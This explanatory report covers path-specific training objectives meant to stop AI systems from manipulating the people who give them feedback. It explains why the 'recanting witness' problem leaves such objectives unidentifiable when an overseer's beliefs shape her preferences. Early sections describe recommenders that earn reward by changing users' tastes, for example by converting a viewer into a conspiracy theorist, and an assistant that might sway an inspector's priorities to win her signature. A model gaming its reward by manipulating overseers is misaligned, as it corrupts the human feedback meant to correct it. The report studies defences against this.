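# Recanting-witness problems when an overseer's beliefs shape their preferences

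## What does it mean to reward an agent along some causal paths and not others?

A path-specific objective trains an AI system by rewarding it for some effects of its actions and not others. AI safety researchers proposed such objectives largely as a defence against manipulation. Developers train many systems on human feedback, in which a person, the overseer, scores what the system did, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The system can raise its score by doing better work or by changing the overseer. A path-specific objective rewards only the better work. The recanting-witness problem appears when these two kinds of influence share part of a causal path, because what the overseer believes also shapes what she wants.

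The worry about changing the overseer applies to ordinary systems such as content recommenders. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) describes a recommender that collects more "likes" by making its users more emotional. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with numbers. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so the system loses 100 points for showing him the first one. But the video also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then awards 100 points for each further video. If the system is scored by Bob's current opinion at each step, its best policy over any run of more than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the slow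 version of this, in which the system's own goals become the user's wishes.

### An inspector, a bridge and six arrows

Suppose an assistant can explain a bridge's condition to an inspector, who must then decide whether to sign the bridge off. A is the assistant's action, either explaining (a) or the default of not explaining (ā). B is the inspector's beliefs about the bridge. P is her preferences, such as how far she puts safety ahead of keeping the road open. R is her feedback, which is the assistant's reward and equals 1 if she signs and 0 if she doesn't.

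Arrows show what can directly affect what. The explanation can change her beliefs (A→B). It can also change her priorities without telling her anything about the bridge, say through a tone that makes caution seem fussy (A→P). And it can affect whether she signs without changing either, perhaps because the message comes with the form already filled in (A→R). Her beliefs and priorities both affect whether she signs (B→R and P→R). Her beliefs can also affect her priorities (B→P), since an inspector who learns of corrosion may come to care more about safety without anyone manipulating her.

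### From arrows to "what would have happened"

A graph alone leaves open how strongly, or even in which direction, one thing affects another. A structural causal model fills this in with a function for each variable and a random noise term for each function:

B = f_B(A, ε_B)

P = f_P(A, B, ε_P)

R = f_R(A, B, P, ε_R)

The noise terms (the ε's) stand for everything about this inspector on this day that the graph leaves out, such as her training, her mood and the last bridge she saw. They are the model's only source of randomness, so the noise and the action together determine everything else. The version in *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another, so no hidden factor drives both her beliefs and her priorities.

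An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions and the noise unchanged. B(a) is then the belief this particular inspector would hold if the assistant explained, and B(ā) is the belief she would hold if it didn't. An experimenter can learn how B(a) and B(ā) are each distributed by explaining to one group of inspectors and staying silent with another, but can't observe both beliefs for the same inspector on the same day.

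Interventions can also nest. R(B(a)) is the feedback the inspector would give if the assistant said nothing but she still held the belief that the explanation would have produced. We compute it by running the model once with the explanation to find her belief, then again with the same noise and no explanation, but with her belief set to that value. With all its inputs written out, R(B(a)) is R(ā, B(a), P(ā, B(a))). Her priorities respond to the belief we set because the intervention leaves the arrow from B to P in place.

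Everitt and colleagues mark some nodes of the graph as decisions and others as utilities, the things the agent's training maximises, to form a causal influence diagram. In the bridge case, A is the decision and R is the utility. The diagram helps identify which variables the agent has reason to steer. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when, under every optimal policy, the agent's expected reward would differ if that variable alone behaved as though the agent had chosen differently. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility.

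"Admits" is a deliberately weak term. It means only that some set of functions fitting the graph would produce the incentive, and the actual functions may not be among them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, which is the useful result for a safety argument, but never that one is present.

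Both of the inspector's mental states lie on causal paths from A to R. Her beliefs (B) lie on A→B→R. Her priorities (P) lie on A→P→R and also on A→B→P→R, so even if the arrow from A to P were cut, A could still influence her priorities through her beliefs.

### Pearl's recipe

Holding the variables on other causal paths fixed often fails to isolate the effect we want to measure along one path. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. A manufacturer who plans to remove the side effect wants to know how well the drug would then work. Giving every patient the same dose of aspirin won't show this, because people also take aspirin for other reasons and in different amounts. The manufacturer needs to know how each patient would do with the drug and the amount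 of aspirin they would have taken without it. Pearl describes this as deactivating a path rather than fixing a variable.

His general definition of a path-specific effect turns the idea into a procedure:

1. Choose a reference action ā, and sort the arrows into open ones and blocked ones.
2. Run the model under ā and record the value of every variable.
3. Run it again under a, with the same noise. Along an open arrow, pass on the value from the new run. Along a blocked arrow, pass on the value recorded under ā.
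4. Subtract the outcome of the reference run from the outcome of the new run.

Now apply it to the inspector. Suppose a designer wants no credit to flow through her priorities, and so blocks both arrows into P (A→P and B→P) while leaving the rest open. Her belief becomes B(a), because the explanation reaches it freely. Her priorities become P(ā, B(ā)), exactly what they would have been with no explanation. The feedback is then R(a, B(a), P(ā, B(ā))). The amount subtracted in the last step is the same whichever action the assistant takes, so it cannot alter which action comes out best and can be dropped. What remains, averaged over inspectors, is

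E[R(a, B(a), P(ā, B(ā)))].

Call this the held-preference objective. Beliefs respond to the action, and preferences stay as they would have been under the default.

### Delicate state, and a person on a path

Pearl wanted to measure path-specific effects, while Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed training agents on them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, the agent's reward is the path-specific effect of its action instead of the total effect. The proposal is meant for parts of the world they call delicate, meaning both subtle and manipulable. A part of the world is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, perhaps because no ethical ranking of its possible values exists, or because one exists but nobody trusts the designers to write it down. It is manipulable if deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person's preferences seem to be a clear example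 of both.

Their small example involves an agent, an ice-cream cone and a person standing in the way. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives after the ice cream has melted and gets a reward of 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but trying it achieves nothing while the person is blocking it. The agent can also push the person into the river, which gives a reward of 0 in itself. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person into the river and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10.

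If the person's position is treated as delicate, the new objective scores every plan as though the person were still standing on the path, whatever the agent has done. Barging still earns 0, and so does taking the short path afterwards, because the person still blocks it in the imagined world. The long path earns 1, so the agent chooses it. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes such an agent as choosing while "imagining that it cannot influence" the delicate variable. The graph behind the objective has no arrow from the action to the person's position, so no path from the action to reward runs through that position, and the test for a control incentive is negative.

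Barging is no longer useful to the agent here, even though nothing penalizes it. Deducting 11 points for barging would also have worked in so simple a world, because the rude route would then net −1 and the long path would score higher. But to set a penalty, designers need to know how bad a harm is, and for subtle harms they don't. The agent also still takes the person's position into account. Farquhar and colleagues tried an agent that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes knocks the person in by accident. After that, the agent takes the short path, because the score now starts from where the person actually is.

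The inspector's priorities correspond to the person's position, and getting her signature by making her care less about safety corresponds to the short path.

Removing the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state doesn't guarantee that the state comes to no harm. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that influence nobody aimed at the delicate state should be unlikely to damage it. They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens immediately when pressed correctly in the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Their second experiment tests a case without stability, a simulated recommender system whose users grow fonder of whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop the drift, some of which occurred even when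 the recommendations were random.

A designer could instead penalise any change in preferences. Ward and colleagues argue that this has the odd result of giving the agent a reason to stop people developing new interests. Under a path-specific objective, the agent has no reason to cause or prevent such changes.

### Why open the path through beliefs?

Blocking beliefs along with preferences would be simpler, but it would also remove much of the agent's incentive to inform the overseer. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) trained a signaller in a game where a second player must bet on a number that only the signaller can see. The signaller scores mainly when the bet is right, but it can sometimes score more by misleading the other player. When its objective excluded all influence over the other player, the signaller stopped deceiving,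 but it also learned nothing, because every policy scored the same. Similarly, an assistant that gets no credit for what the inspector comes to believe has little reason to explain the bridge well.

The inspector's beliefs also differ in kind from her preferences, at least in easy cases. The bridge is either corroded or not, so a designer can in principle check whether an explanation left her better informed. No comparable measurement settles how much she should care about traffic. Current definitions of manipulation partly fit this distinction. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) counts any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour as persuasion, and reserves "manipulation" for persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Changing someone's mind with a true and open explanation is not manipulation by that standard.

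The distinction between beliefs and preferences is still only a rough proxy for the distinction between teaching and manipulation. The same work treats deception, which operates through beliefs, as a special case of manipulation. An assistant that lies about the corrosion uses the open path through beliefs, so a designer who opens that path needs another safeguard for honesty. Farquhar and colleagues give political beliefs as an example of delicate state, and they call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Leaving beliefs open and preferences closed seems a reasonable policy for an inspector assessing a bridge, but it is much shakier for a voter in an election.

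### One belief, two values

Even in the bridge case, the arrow from B to P causes a problem. In R(a, B(a), P(ā, B(ā))), the inspector decides whether to sign using B(a), her belief after the explanation, but her priorities come from B(ā), the belief she would have had without it. The score therefore depends on two values of the same person's belief at the same time. Without the arrow, the expression would be R(a, B(a), P(ā)), and her belief would appear only once. Causal inference specialists call a variable in B's position a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, beyond effects within a single time-step, their path-specific effects are not identifiable from experiments.

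A quantity is identifiable when the causal graph and the available data determine its value. A quantity that is not identifiable can still be meaningful. Here we generously take the data to be the results of every experiment anyone could run. Carey uses a sprinkler and a lawn to show how a quantity can still fail this test. The numbers below are adjusted so that the two models match exactly.

In one model, nine lawns in ten are healthy only with the sprinkler on, and the tenth is healthy only with it off. In the other, eight in ten are healthy only with the sprinkler on, one is healthy regardless, and one is unhealthy regardless. Both models give nine healthy lawns in ten with the sprinklers on and one in ten with them off, so no experiment on sprinklers and lawns can distinguish the models. But the sprinkler harms one lawn in ten in the first model and none in the second, where a harmed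 lawn is one that would be healthy without the sprinkler and unhealthy with it. How many lawns the sprinkler harms is a cross-world question because it concerns what a single lawn would do under two settings that can't both happen.

The question does have a definite answer within each model, though, and the same is true of the held-preference objective. Given the functions and the noise, anyone can run the inspector twice and compute her score. The experiments don't determine which functions and noise are right, but extra assumptions might.

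A worse complaint is that the objective is not defined. Suppose that without an explanation, the inspector would suspect a crack in the east pier and make repairing it her first priority. The explanation convinces her that the pier is sound. The objective then depends on whether she would sign if she were sure there was no crack but her first priority was still to repair it. The function f_R will return a number for this case, because a function in a structural causal model must return a value for every combination of inputs. But it is unclear whether any fact about the real inspector could make that number right or wrong, and no further experiment would help.

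## Why does a belief that shapes preferences become a "recanting witness"?

Even if every combination of belief and priority describes a possible inspector, including one who is sure the pier has no crack and still wants the crack repaired first, experiments can't determine the score under the held-preference objective. That score depends on how many inspectors have each combination, which no experiment measures. The difficulty comes from cutting the arrow B→P while leaving B→R open.

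### From one inspector to an average

Suppose the explanation would give an inspector belief b, whereas in silence she would hold belief b'. Let p be the priority she would have under ā with belief b'. The objective scores the feedback she would give with action a, belief b and priority p. If the designer had cut only A→P, her priority would also have been based on b, and b' would not have been needed.

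The objective averages this feedback over all inspectors. Grouping them by their values of b, b' and p gives

E[R(a, B(a), P(ā, B(ā)))] = Σ r(a,b,p) · Pr(p | ā,b') · Pr(B(a)=b, B(ā)=b'),

where the sum runs over all values of b, b' and p. Here r(a,b,p) is the average feedback when an experimenter sets the action, the belief and the priority to those values. Pr(p | ā,b') is the chance of priority p when an experimenter sets the action to ā and the belief to b'. The last factor is the coupling, the share of inspectors who would believe b with the explanation and b' without it.

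Writing the average as a product assumes that the noise terms are independent. Once the inputs are fixed, feedback depends only on ε_R, priorities only on ε_P, and both beliefs only on ε_B. Knowing an inspector's two beliefs therefore doesn't help predict what priorities she would form from a given belief, or what feedback she would give with given beliefs and priorities.

An experimenter who could set inspectors' beliefs and priorities could measure the first two factors directly, but not the coupling, because no inspector can be observed under both beliefs. Separate groups of inspectors give only the totals in the margins of a table, and the formula requires the cells inside it. With two possible beliefs there are four cells, and the margins leave one number undetermined. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, derive the same expansion in different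 notation and cannot identify the same factor.

This problem requires all three of the arrows A→B, B→P and B→R. Without B→P, the second factor would be the same for every b', so summing over b' would leave only Pr(B(a)=b), which an experiment can supply. Without B→R, summing over b would likewise leave only Pr(B(ā)=b'). Without A→B, each inspector would have the same belief under a and ā.

### The witness and the kite

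Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, worked out which path-specific effects have this problem. In their criterion, a variable other than the action is a recanting witness if

- a directed path of open arrows runs from the action to the variable,
- a directed path of open arrows runs from the variable to the outcome, and
- another directed path from the variable to the outcome contains a blocked arrow.

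If any variable meets all three conditions, experiments do not determine the effect. The inspector's belief meets them because A→B and B→R are open and B→P→R is blocked at its first arrow.

Avin and colleagues call the pattern a kite. One line runs from the action to the witness, then splits into two routes that meet again at the outcome. The variable is called a "recanting witness" because, like a courtroom witness who changes their testimony, it "tries to have it both ways". It behaves as though the action had happened along one route and as though it had not along the other.

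Their example is the AIDS drug AZT. In a simplified picture, the drug can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. All of these affect survival directly except headaches, which affect it only through the painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how patients would do on AZT if they took only the painkillers they would have taken without it. Experiments can answer that question, but not the same question about antibiotics. The antibiotics a patient would have taken without AZT depend on whether she would have had pneumonia without it, while her survival also depends directly on whether she has pneumonia with it. Headaches don't cause this problem because they affect survival only through painkillers, so the calculation needs only one value for them.

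Statisticians call this structure "intermediate confounding". *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (Le, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an earlier link in a causal chain that affects both a later link and the outcome. One of the quantities it analyses is the held-preference objective, written in different notation.

A job-training trial discussed by Steen and Vansteelandt closely resembles the inspector's case. Researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and sent another 552 a booklet. The workshops might ease depression by helping people find work. They might also raise people's confidence, which could both help them find work and improve their mood directly. Confidence corresponds to B and employment to P. Researchers usually adjust for a confounder by comparing people with the same level of it, but comparing only equally confident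 people would remove any effect the workshops had on employment by raising confidence, which is part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

### Two models that every experiment confuses

Avin and colleagues prove that experiments cannot determine a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. They construct two small models that produce the same results in every experiment but have different values for the effect. The sprinkler example worked similarly but did not extend to a path-specific effect.

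In the bridge example, suppose there are three equally common kinds of inspector, one for each value of ε_B. Each inspector either thinks the bridge is sound or doubts it.

| Kind of inspector | First model: if silent | First model: if explained | Second model: if silent | Second model: if explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | doubts | sound | sound | sound |
| 2 | sound | doubts | sound | doubts |
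| 3 | sound | doubts | doubts | doubts |

In both models, the probability that an inspector thinks the bridge is sound is 2/3 if the assistant says nothing and 1/3 if it explains. An experimenter therefore can't tell the models apart by comparing inspectors who heard the explanation with those who didn't. Installing beliefs directly doesn't help, because that bypasses the only function on which the models differ. Yet in the first model, a third of inspectors would doubt the bridge if the assistant said nothing and think it sound after the explanation, perhaps because they had feared something worse, while in the second model no inspector would respond this way.

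The rest of the kite has the same functions in both models. An inspector who thinks the bridge is sound prioritizes keeping the road open, and one who doubts it prioritizes safety. She signs if she thinks the bridge is sound or if she prioritizes keeping the road open. Otherwise, she decides by tossing a fair coin.

The held-preference objective pairs each inspector's belief after the explanation with her priorities in silence. In the first model, every inspector thinks the bridge is sound in one of the two cases, so every inspector signs and the score is 1. In the second model, a third of inspectors doubt the bridge either way and only half of those sign, so the score is 5/6. Staying silent scores 5/6 in both models. An agent trained on the first model would therefore explain, and an agent trained on the second would have no reason to prefer explaining to silence. (Avin and colleagues cut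 the other side of the kite in their version, which gives the same two numbers.)

The general proof reduces every graph with a recanting witness to this kite. It treats a long path as a single arrow by composing the functions along it. Extra arrows can't make the effect identifiable, because in some models that fit the larger graph those arrows have no influence. For variables with more than two values, Avin and colleagues choose the remaining probability tables to be invertible matrices, so that two different couplings always lead to different distributions of the outcome.

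The theorem concerns what the graph alone guarantees, but the problem does not arise for some functions. If beliefs and priorities contributed separately to feedback and their contributions added up, the margins of the table would be enough. They are not enough for the coin-tossing inspector, because her priorities affect her feedback only when she doubts the bridge.

### Why better experiments and independent noise don't help

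Larger samples can't help, since the two models would still agree even with data from infinitely many inspectors. More inventive experiments help more than one might expect, but they aren't enough either.

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, describe a camera system that issues speeding tickets. Auditors suspect that the software penalises certain car colours. They can edit the footage so that the software receives images of a red car, although drivers and pedestrians reacted to a blue one. The colour then actually has two values at once, red for the software and blue for everybody else.

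Suppose an experimenter could control the inputs to each process in the inspector's head. The inspector hears the explanation and decides whether to sign using the belief it gives her, B(a). Meanwhile, the experimenter feeds the default action and a belief b' into the process that forms her priorities. This would measure R(a, B(a), P(ā, b')) for any b' the experimenter chooses. But the objective needs b' to be the belief that this same inspector would have formed in silence, and finding that belief would require running her belief-forming process a second time. Raghavan and Bareinboim assume that any unit, such as a patient or an inspector, can go through each causal mechanism at most once, which rules out a second run.

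Park and Lee (2026) make the same distinction in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, where they design learning agents that can use such split experiments. They specify what the experimenter can do, because a counterfactual can be well defined mathematically even when no available experiment can measure it.

A simpler idea is to ask the inspector what she believes before and after the explanation. This gives two beliefs from one person, but the objective requires the belief she would have held afterwards if nobody had explained, which may not match her earlier belief. The two are the same if her belief would not have changed in silence, which a silent control group could help to check. They can differ if she would have kept thinking about the bridge, or if the default action is a different message instead of silence. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021), in *An Interventionist Approach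 to Mediation Analysis*, say that testing one person under both conditions is legitimate only in rare circumstances.

Robins and colleagues propose splitting the treatment into parts. For example, a nicotine-free cigarette would deliver only the substances other than nicotine. In some problems, a trial that assigns the parts separately can measure an effect that the original trial could not. This approach also fails when there is a recanting witness. Suppose a designer splits the explanation into its facts and its tone. If only the facts affect the inspector's belief, then she ends up with either B(a) or B(ā), and that same belief affects both her priorities and her feedback. If the facts and the tone both affect her belief, sending one without the other may give her a belief that is neither B(a) nor B(ā). They conclude that when a recanting witness is the obstacle, further interventions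 on the variables in the graph would not identify the effect.

The remaining option is to make an assumption. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) compares possible experiments by cost, and its list of candidates includes the probability that a person would get diabetes if physically active but not otherwise. The list gives this entry a cost like the others but marks it as an assumption, because no trial can measure it. An analyst can decide on other grounds that the probability is zero. Similarly, a designer could assume that explanations never turn a doubting inspector into a confident one, which would rule out the first bridge model and keep the second. That assumption might well be right, but it would not be based on the experiments.

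Independent noise is a strong assumption, but it is not enough here, since the bridge models have independent noise and still give different answers. It is enough in simpler graphs. If the explanation affected the inspector's priorities directly and never through her beliefs, for example, every factor in the formula would come from an experiment. But independence concerns the noise terms of *different* variables, while B(a) and B(ā) come from the same function with the same noise term. The independence of ε_B and ε_P therefore does not determine what f_B gives for the same kind of inspector under two different actions.

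Independence may also be unrealistic. Some inspectors are more anxious than others, and anxiety could affect both what they believe about a bridge and how much they prioritize safety. If the graph leaves anxiety out, even the product formula fails.

### Sliding the cuts back to the action

Avin and colleagues also prove a converse, that experiments determine the path-specific effect if the graph has no recanting witness and the noise terms are independent. Any such effect is equivalent to one that blocks only arrows leaving the action.

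The proof moves blocks backwards through the graph. If all the arrows out of a variable are blocked, everything downstream receives that variable's default value. Unblocking those arrows and blocking all the arrows *into* the variable gives the same result, because the variable then takes its default value. A second rule removes any block that is redundant because every path through it is already blocked further upstream.

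In the AZT example, a block on the arrow from painkillers to survival moves back to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, and then to the arrow from AZT to headaches, where it stops because that arrow starts at the action. A block on the arrow from antibiotics to survival moves back only as far as the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics, because pneumonia's direct arrow to survival is open.

In the inspector's case, we can move a block on P→R back to A→P and B→P. The block on A→P is already next to the action. We could move the block on B→P back to A→B only if B→R were also blocked, but the designer has left B→R open.

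Three arrows leave the action in this graph (A→B, A→P and A→R), and each can be open or blocked, which gives eight possible objectives. If the noise is independent, experiments can determine the score under all eight, but the held-preference objective isn't equivalent to any of them. Robins and colleagues call identifiable effects of this kind "edge consistent", meaning that each arrow leaving the action carries only one value of the action.

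### The same arrow in the original proposal

The graph that Farquhar and colleagues use for path-specific objectives already contains the arrow that causes the recanting-witness problem. They divide the world at each time-step t into a delicate part, Z_t, and a robust part, S_t. A designer who wants to protect the inspector's preferences but leave her beliefs open to influence would put her preferences in Z_t and her beliefs in S_t.

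Farquhar and colleagues cut the arrows from actions to the delicate state, Z, to remove the agent's incentive to control it. They also cut the arrows from S to the next step's Z, because the agent could otherwise influence Z indirectly through S. The arrow from S to Z plays the same role as B→P. The arrows from S to the reward stay open, as B→R does, and they identify S_1, the robust state just after the first action, as a recanting witness.

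Their statement of the criterion contains a slip. As printed, an effect is not identifiable if and only if there is "no" witness node, which reverses what Avin and colleagues proved. The example of S_1 makes the intended meaning clear. They also require only some path from the action to the witness, while the original criterion requires an open one. If every such path were blocked, the witness would keep its default value on both routes and there would be no conflict.

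Their exception for effects within a single time-step is correct for their graph because each state variable depends only on the step before. The first action affects S_1 and Z_1 separately, and S_1 can't affect the delicate state until Z_2. Computing the reward at the first step therefore requires only one value of S_1.

An inspector's beliefs and preferences may not change on that schedule. She reads the explanation, learns about the corrosion, starts to care more about safety and then gives her feedback, all within what a designer would probably count as one step. The graph needs an arrow from S_1 to Z_1 to represent this. The first reward then depends on S_1 directly through an open arrow and indirectly through a blocked one, so the whole kite fits inside a single step and the exception no longer applies.

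Dividing time more finely doesn't restore the exception. If the overseer's beliefs change in one step and her priorities in the next, her feedback comes after both, so the effect on it takes more than one step. The exception would survive only if the system collected her feedback before her new beliefs changed her priorities.

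## How far can the score of one explanation vary when every experiment agrees?

The missing coupling matters because couplings that fit every experiment can give very different scores. In a small, hypothetical version of the bridge case, a single explanation can score anything from 0.1 to 0.7, depending on the coupling. This range was calculated for this report, building on the proof by Avin and colleagues that experiments do not determine the coupling.

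### One unknown number

Suppose the inspector has two plans, one to close the bridge for repairs and one to keep it open. B is 1 if she believes the bridge is weak and 0 if she believes it is sound. P is 1 if she puts safety before speed and 0 if she puts speed first. For either variable, a value of 1 favors closing the bridge and a value of 0 favors keeping it open. If B and P are equal, she signs the plan they both favor and R is 1. Otherwise she defers the decision and R is 0.

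The inspector's priority follows her belief, so P = B unless an experimenter intervenes. The explanation directly changes only her belief. In trials, 40% of inspectors think the bridge is weak if the assistant stays silent (ā), and 70% do if it explains (a).

Let q be the share of inspectors who would think the bridge weak in both cases. The other shares follow by subtraction:

| Belief in silence | Belief after the explanation | Share of inspectors | Share if q = 0.1 | Share if q = 0.4 | New belief with old priority |
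|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | q | 0.1 | 0.4 | signs |
| sound | weak | 0.7 − q | 0.6 | 0.3 | defers |
| weak | sound | 0.4 − q | 0.3 | 0 | defers |
| sound | sound | q − 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | signs |

No share can be negative, so q must lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Any value in that range gives the same 40% and 70%, and the same results when an experimenter sets beliefs or priorities directly.

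Tian and Pearl (2013) reach these limits a different way in *Probabilities of Causation*. They bound the share of people who would show an effect with a treatment but not without it. Here that share is 0.7 − q, and their formula puts it between 0.3 and 0.6. They also prove that the limits are sharp, so tightening them requires more assumptions or another kind of data.

Under the held-preference objective, the inspector's priority still follows her belief in silence, so she signs only if her two beliefs agree. That gives a score of

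q + (q − 0.1) = 2q − 0.1.

A trial can't distinguish between the following two explanations. At q = 0.1, the score is 0.1, and the explanation changes 90% of inspectors' minds, convincing 60% that the bridge is weak and 30% that it is sound. At q = 0.4, the score is 0.7, and the explanation convinces 30% of inspectors that the bridge is weak and changes no one else's mind.

Finer-grained beliefs leave more unknowns. With ten degrees of confidence instead of two, the table has 100 cells and the trials fix only 19 independent totals, which leaves 81 free numbers. A computer can still find the lowest and highest possible scores. *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming* (2026) gives a method for any nested counterfactual, assuming only an order in which the variables can affect one another. Even a correct range may not be useful, however. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in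 *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, review bounds for closely related quantities and warn that they can be wide.

### Explain, or hand the case over?

A wide range does no harm if one action is better throughout it. Suppose, though, that the assistant must either explain or hand the case to a second reviewer, who signs half the time whatever the inspector thinks. Silence is still the default for comparison, but the assistant isn't allowed to choose it. (Farquhar and colleagues let designers take the default from a hypothetical policy, so it need not be a real option.)

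The assistant scores 0.5 for handing over, whatever q is, because the inspector's beliefs no longer affect the feedback. It scores more than 0.5 for explaining if q is above 0.3, and less if q is below 0.3. Two teams could therefore build simulators that reproduce every trial perfectly, train an assistant in each, and end up with one assistant that explains and another that hands over.

Plausible assumptions about q also lead to different choices. If explanations never talk anyone out of thinking the bridge is weak, q is 0.4 and explaining scores higher than handing over. If the two beliefs are statistically independent, q is 0.28 and handing over scores higher.

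Doctors can face the same problem. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, consider a doctor who thinks it worse to kill a patient who would have lived untreated than to fail to save one who needed treatment. The better policy then depends on how many patients the treatment harms, which a trial can't reveal. If the doctor weighs the two mistakes equally, the better policy no longer depends on that number.

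Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some comparison. In the bridge case, explaining could score 0.4 less than handing over, while handing over could score at most 0.2 less than explaining, so a cautious designer might hand over. This is a reasonable way to decide without knowing q, but the choice could still be wrong. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their approach to an invasive heart test, the recommendations varied substantially with the costs and the comparison they chose.

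Ordinary records can sometimes help when trials can't. Suppose inspectors used to decide for themselves whether to hear the explanation. Half heard it, and all of them then thought the bridge was weak. One in five of those who declined also thought so, which is 10% of all inspectors. The trials show that 40% of all inspectors would think the bridge weak without the explanation, so the other 30% must be among those who chose to listen, and they would think so with or without it. That makes q at least 0.3, so explaining scores at least as well as handing over.

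Tian and Pearl show more generally that records and experiments together can reveal things that neither reveals alone. This works only if people's choices carry some information about how they would respond. If a coin toss had decided who heard the explanation, the records would have added nothing to the experiments.

### A penalty on teaching

Suppose the assistant may also stay silent. If it does, each inspector's belief matches her priority, so she always signs and silence scores 1. Explaining scores at most 0.7, so an assistant trained on this objective would choose silence whatever q is. The missing coupling does not affect the decision in this case.

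The penalty arises because the objective combines updated beliefs with unrevised priorities. Suppose an inspector who would have thought the bridge sound learns from the explanation that it is weak. She would actually start to put safety first and sign the closure plan, but under the objective she still puts speed first, so she defers. Real inspectors would sign every time after the explanation, just as they would if the agent had said nothing, so an agent trained on their actual feedback would have no reason to prefer either action.

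In this example, a message's score is 1 minus the share of inspectors whose belief it changes, compared with the default. The score doesn't depend on whether the message is true, so an explanation that corrects a dangerous mistake scores the same as a lie that changes the beliefs of as many inspectors. Designers left the path through beliefs open to give the assistant a reason to inform people, but this score discourages it from doing so.

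Farquhar and colleagues note that some defaults give more useful comparisons than others. But changing the default only moves the penalty to the other action. If explaining were the default, it would score 1 and silence would score 2q − 0.1.

Some kinds of feedback don't produce this penalty. With the coin-tossing inspector, explaining never scored below silence. The penalty appears here because the inspector signs only when her belief and priority fit together, and explaining can leave them mismatched when silence would not.

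### When q drops out

Suppose instead that the inspector has only the closure plan to consider. Believing the bridge weak adds 0.5 to her chance of signing, and putting safety first adds another 0.5. The explanation then scores

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55,

whatever q is. Silence scores 0.4, so the penalty on teaching has gone too, and explaining also beats the second reviewer.

Miles, Kanki and colleagues (2015), in *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect*, describe the general condition, which they credit to Tchetgen Tchetgen and VanderWeele. With the action held at a, write r(b,p) for the average feedback r(a,b,p). The coupling drops out if

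r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) = 0.

Changing the belief must change the feedback by the same amount whatever the priority is. An experimenter who could set both the belief and the priority could check this. For the inspector with two plans, the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2, which is the coefficient of q in 2q − 0.1.

How closely priorities follow beliefs also matters. With two beliefs and two priorities, each increase in q changes the score by the sum above multiplied by

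Pr(P=1 | B=1) − Pr(P=1 | B=0).

So far this difference has been 1. If priorities matched beliefs only eight times in ten, it would be 0.6, and the explanation's score would run from 0.26 to 0.62. The range is narrower but still includes 0.5, and the ranking still reverses at q = 0.3. Silence would score 0.8, still higher than the explanation could.

Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that only additive feedback can avoid the problem, unless further assumptions rule out some couplings. They study losses that depend on what would have happened under several possible decisions. Trial data can determine how any two policies compare if and only if the loss is a sum of terms that each depend on the outcome of one decision, plus possibly a term that is the same whichever decision is made, which cancels from the comparison.

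Their example is a judge who can release a defendant, impose supervision or order detention. The judge may regret detaining someone who would have committed no crime if released. That regret depends on one hypothetical outcome, so it causes no difficulty. But the judge may also want an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented. That penalty depends on two outcomes for the same person, and no experiment shows how often they occur together.

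The inspector's two beliefs correspond to these outcomes. The exception for a shared term doesn't help, because the score for silence depends on only one of her beliefs. So if her beliefs affect her priorities, the objective has a fixed score only when beliefs and priorities contribute separately to her feedback.

### Does approval add up?

Human approval probably doesn't have this additive form very often. This is an inference made here from the theorems, none of which is about approval, and from the usual account of rational choice. On that account, people judge a plan by its expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's probability times its value. The probabilities come from people's beliefs and the values from their preferences, so beliefs and preferences are multiplied rather than added.

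Suppose the inspector's value for closing the bridge is the probability that it is weak times the weight she gives to safety, minus a penalty for the delay. Raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 6 points if the weight is 10, and 12 points if it is 20. If the feedback were additive, the gain would be the same in both cases.

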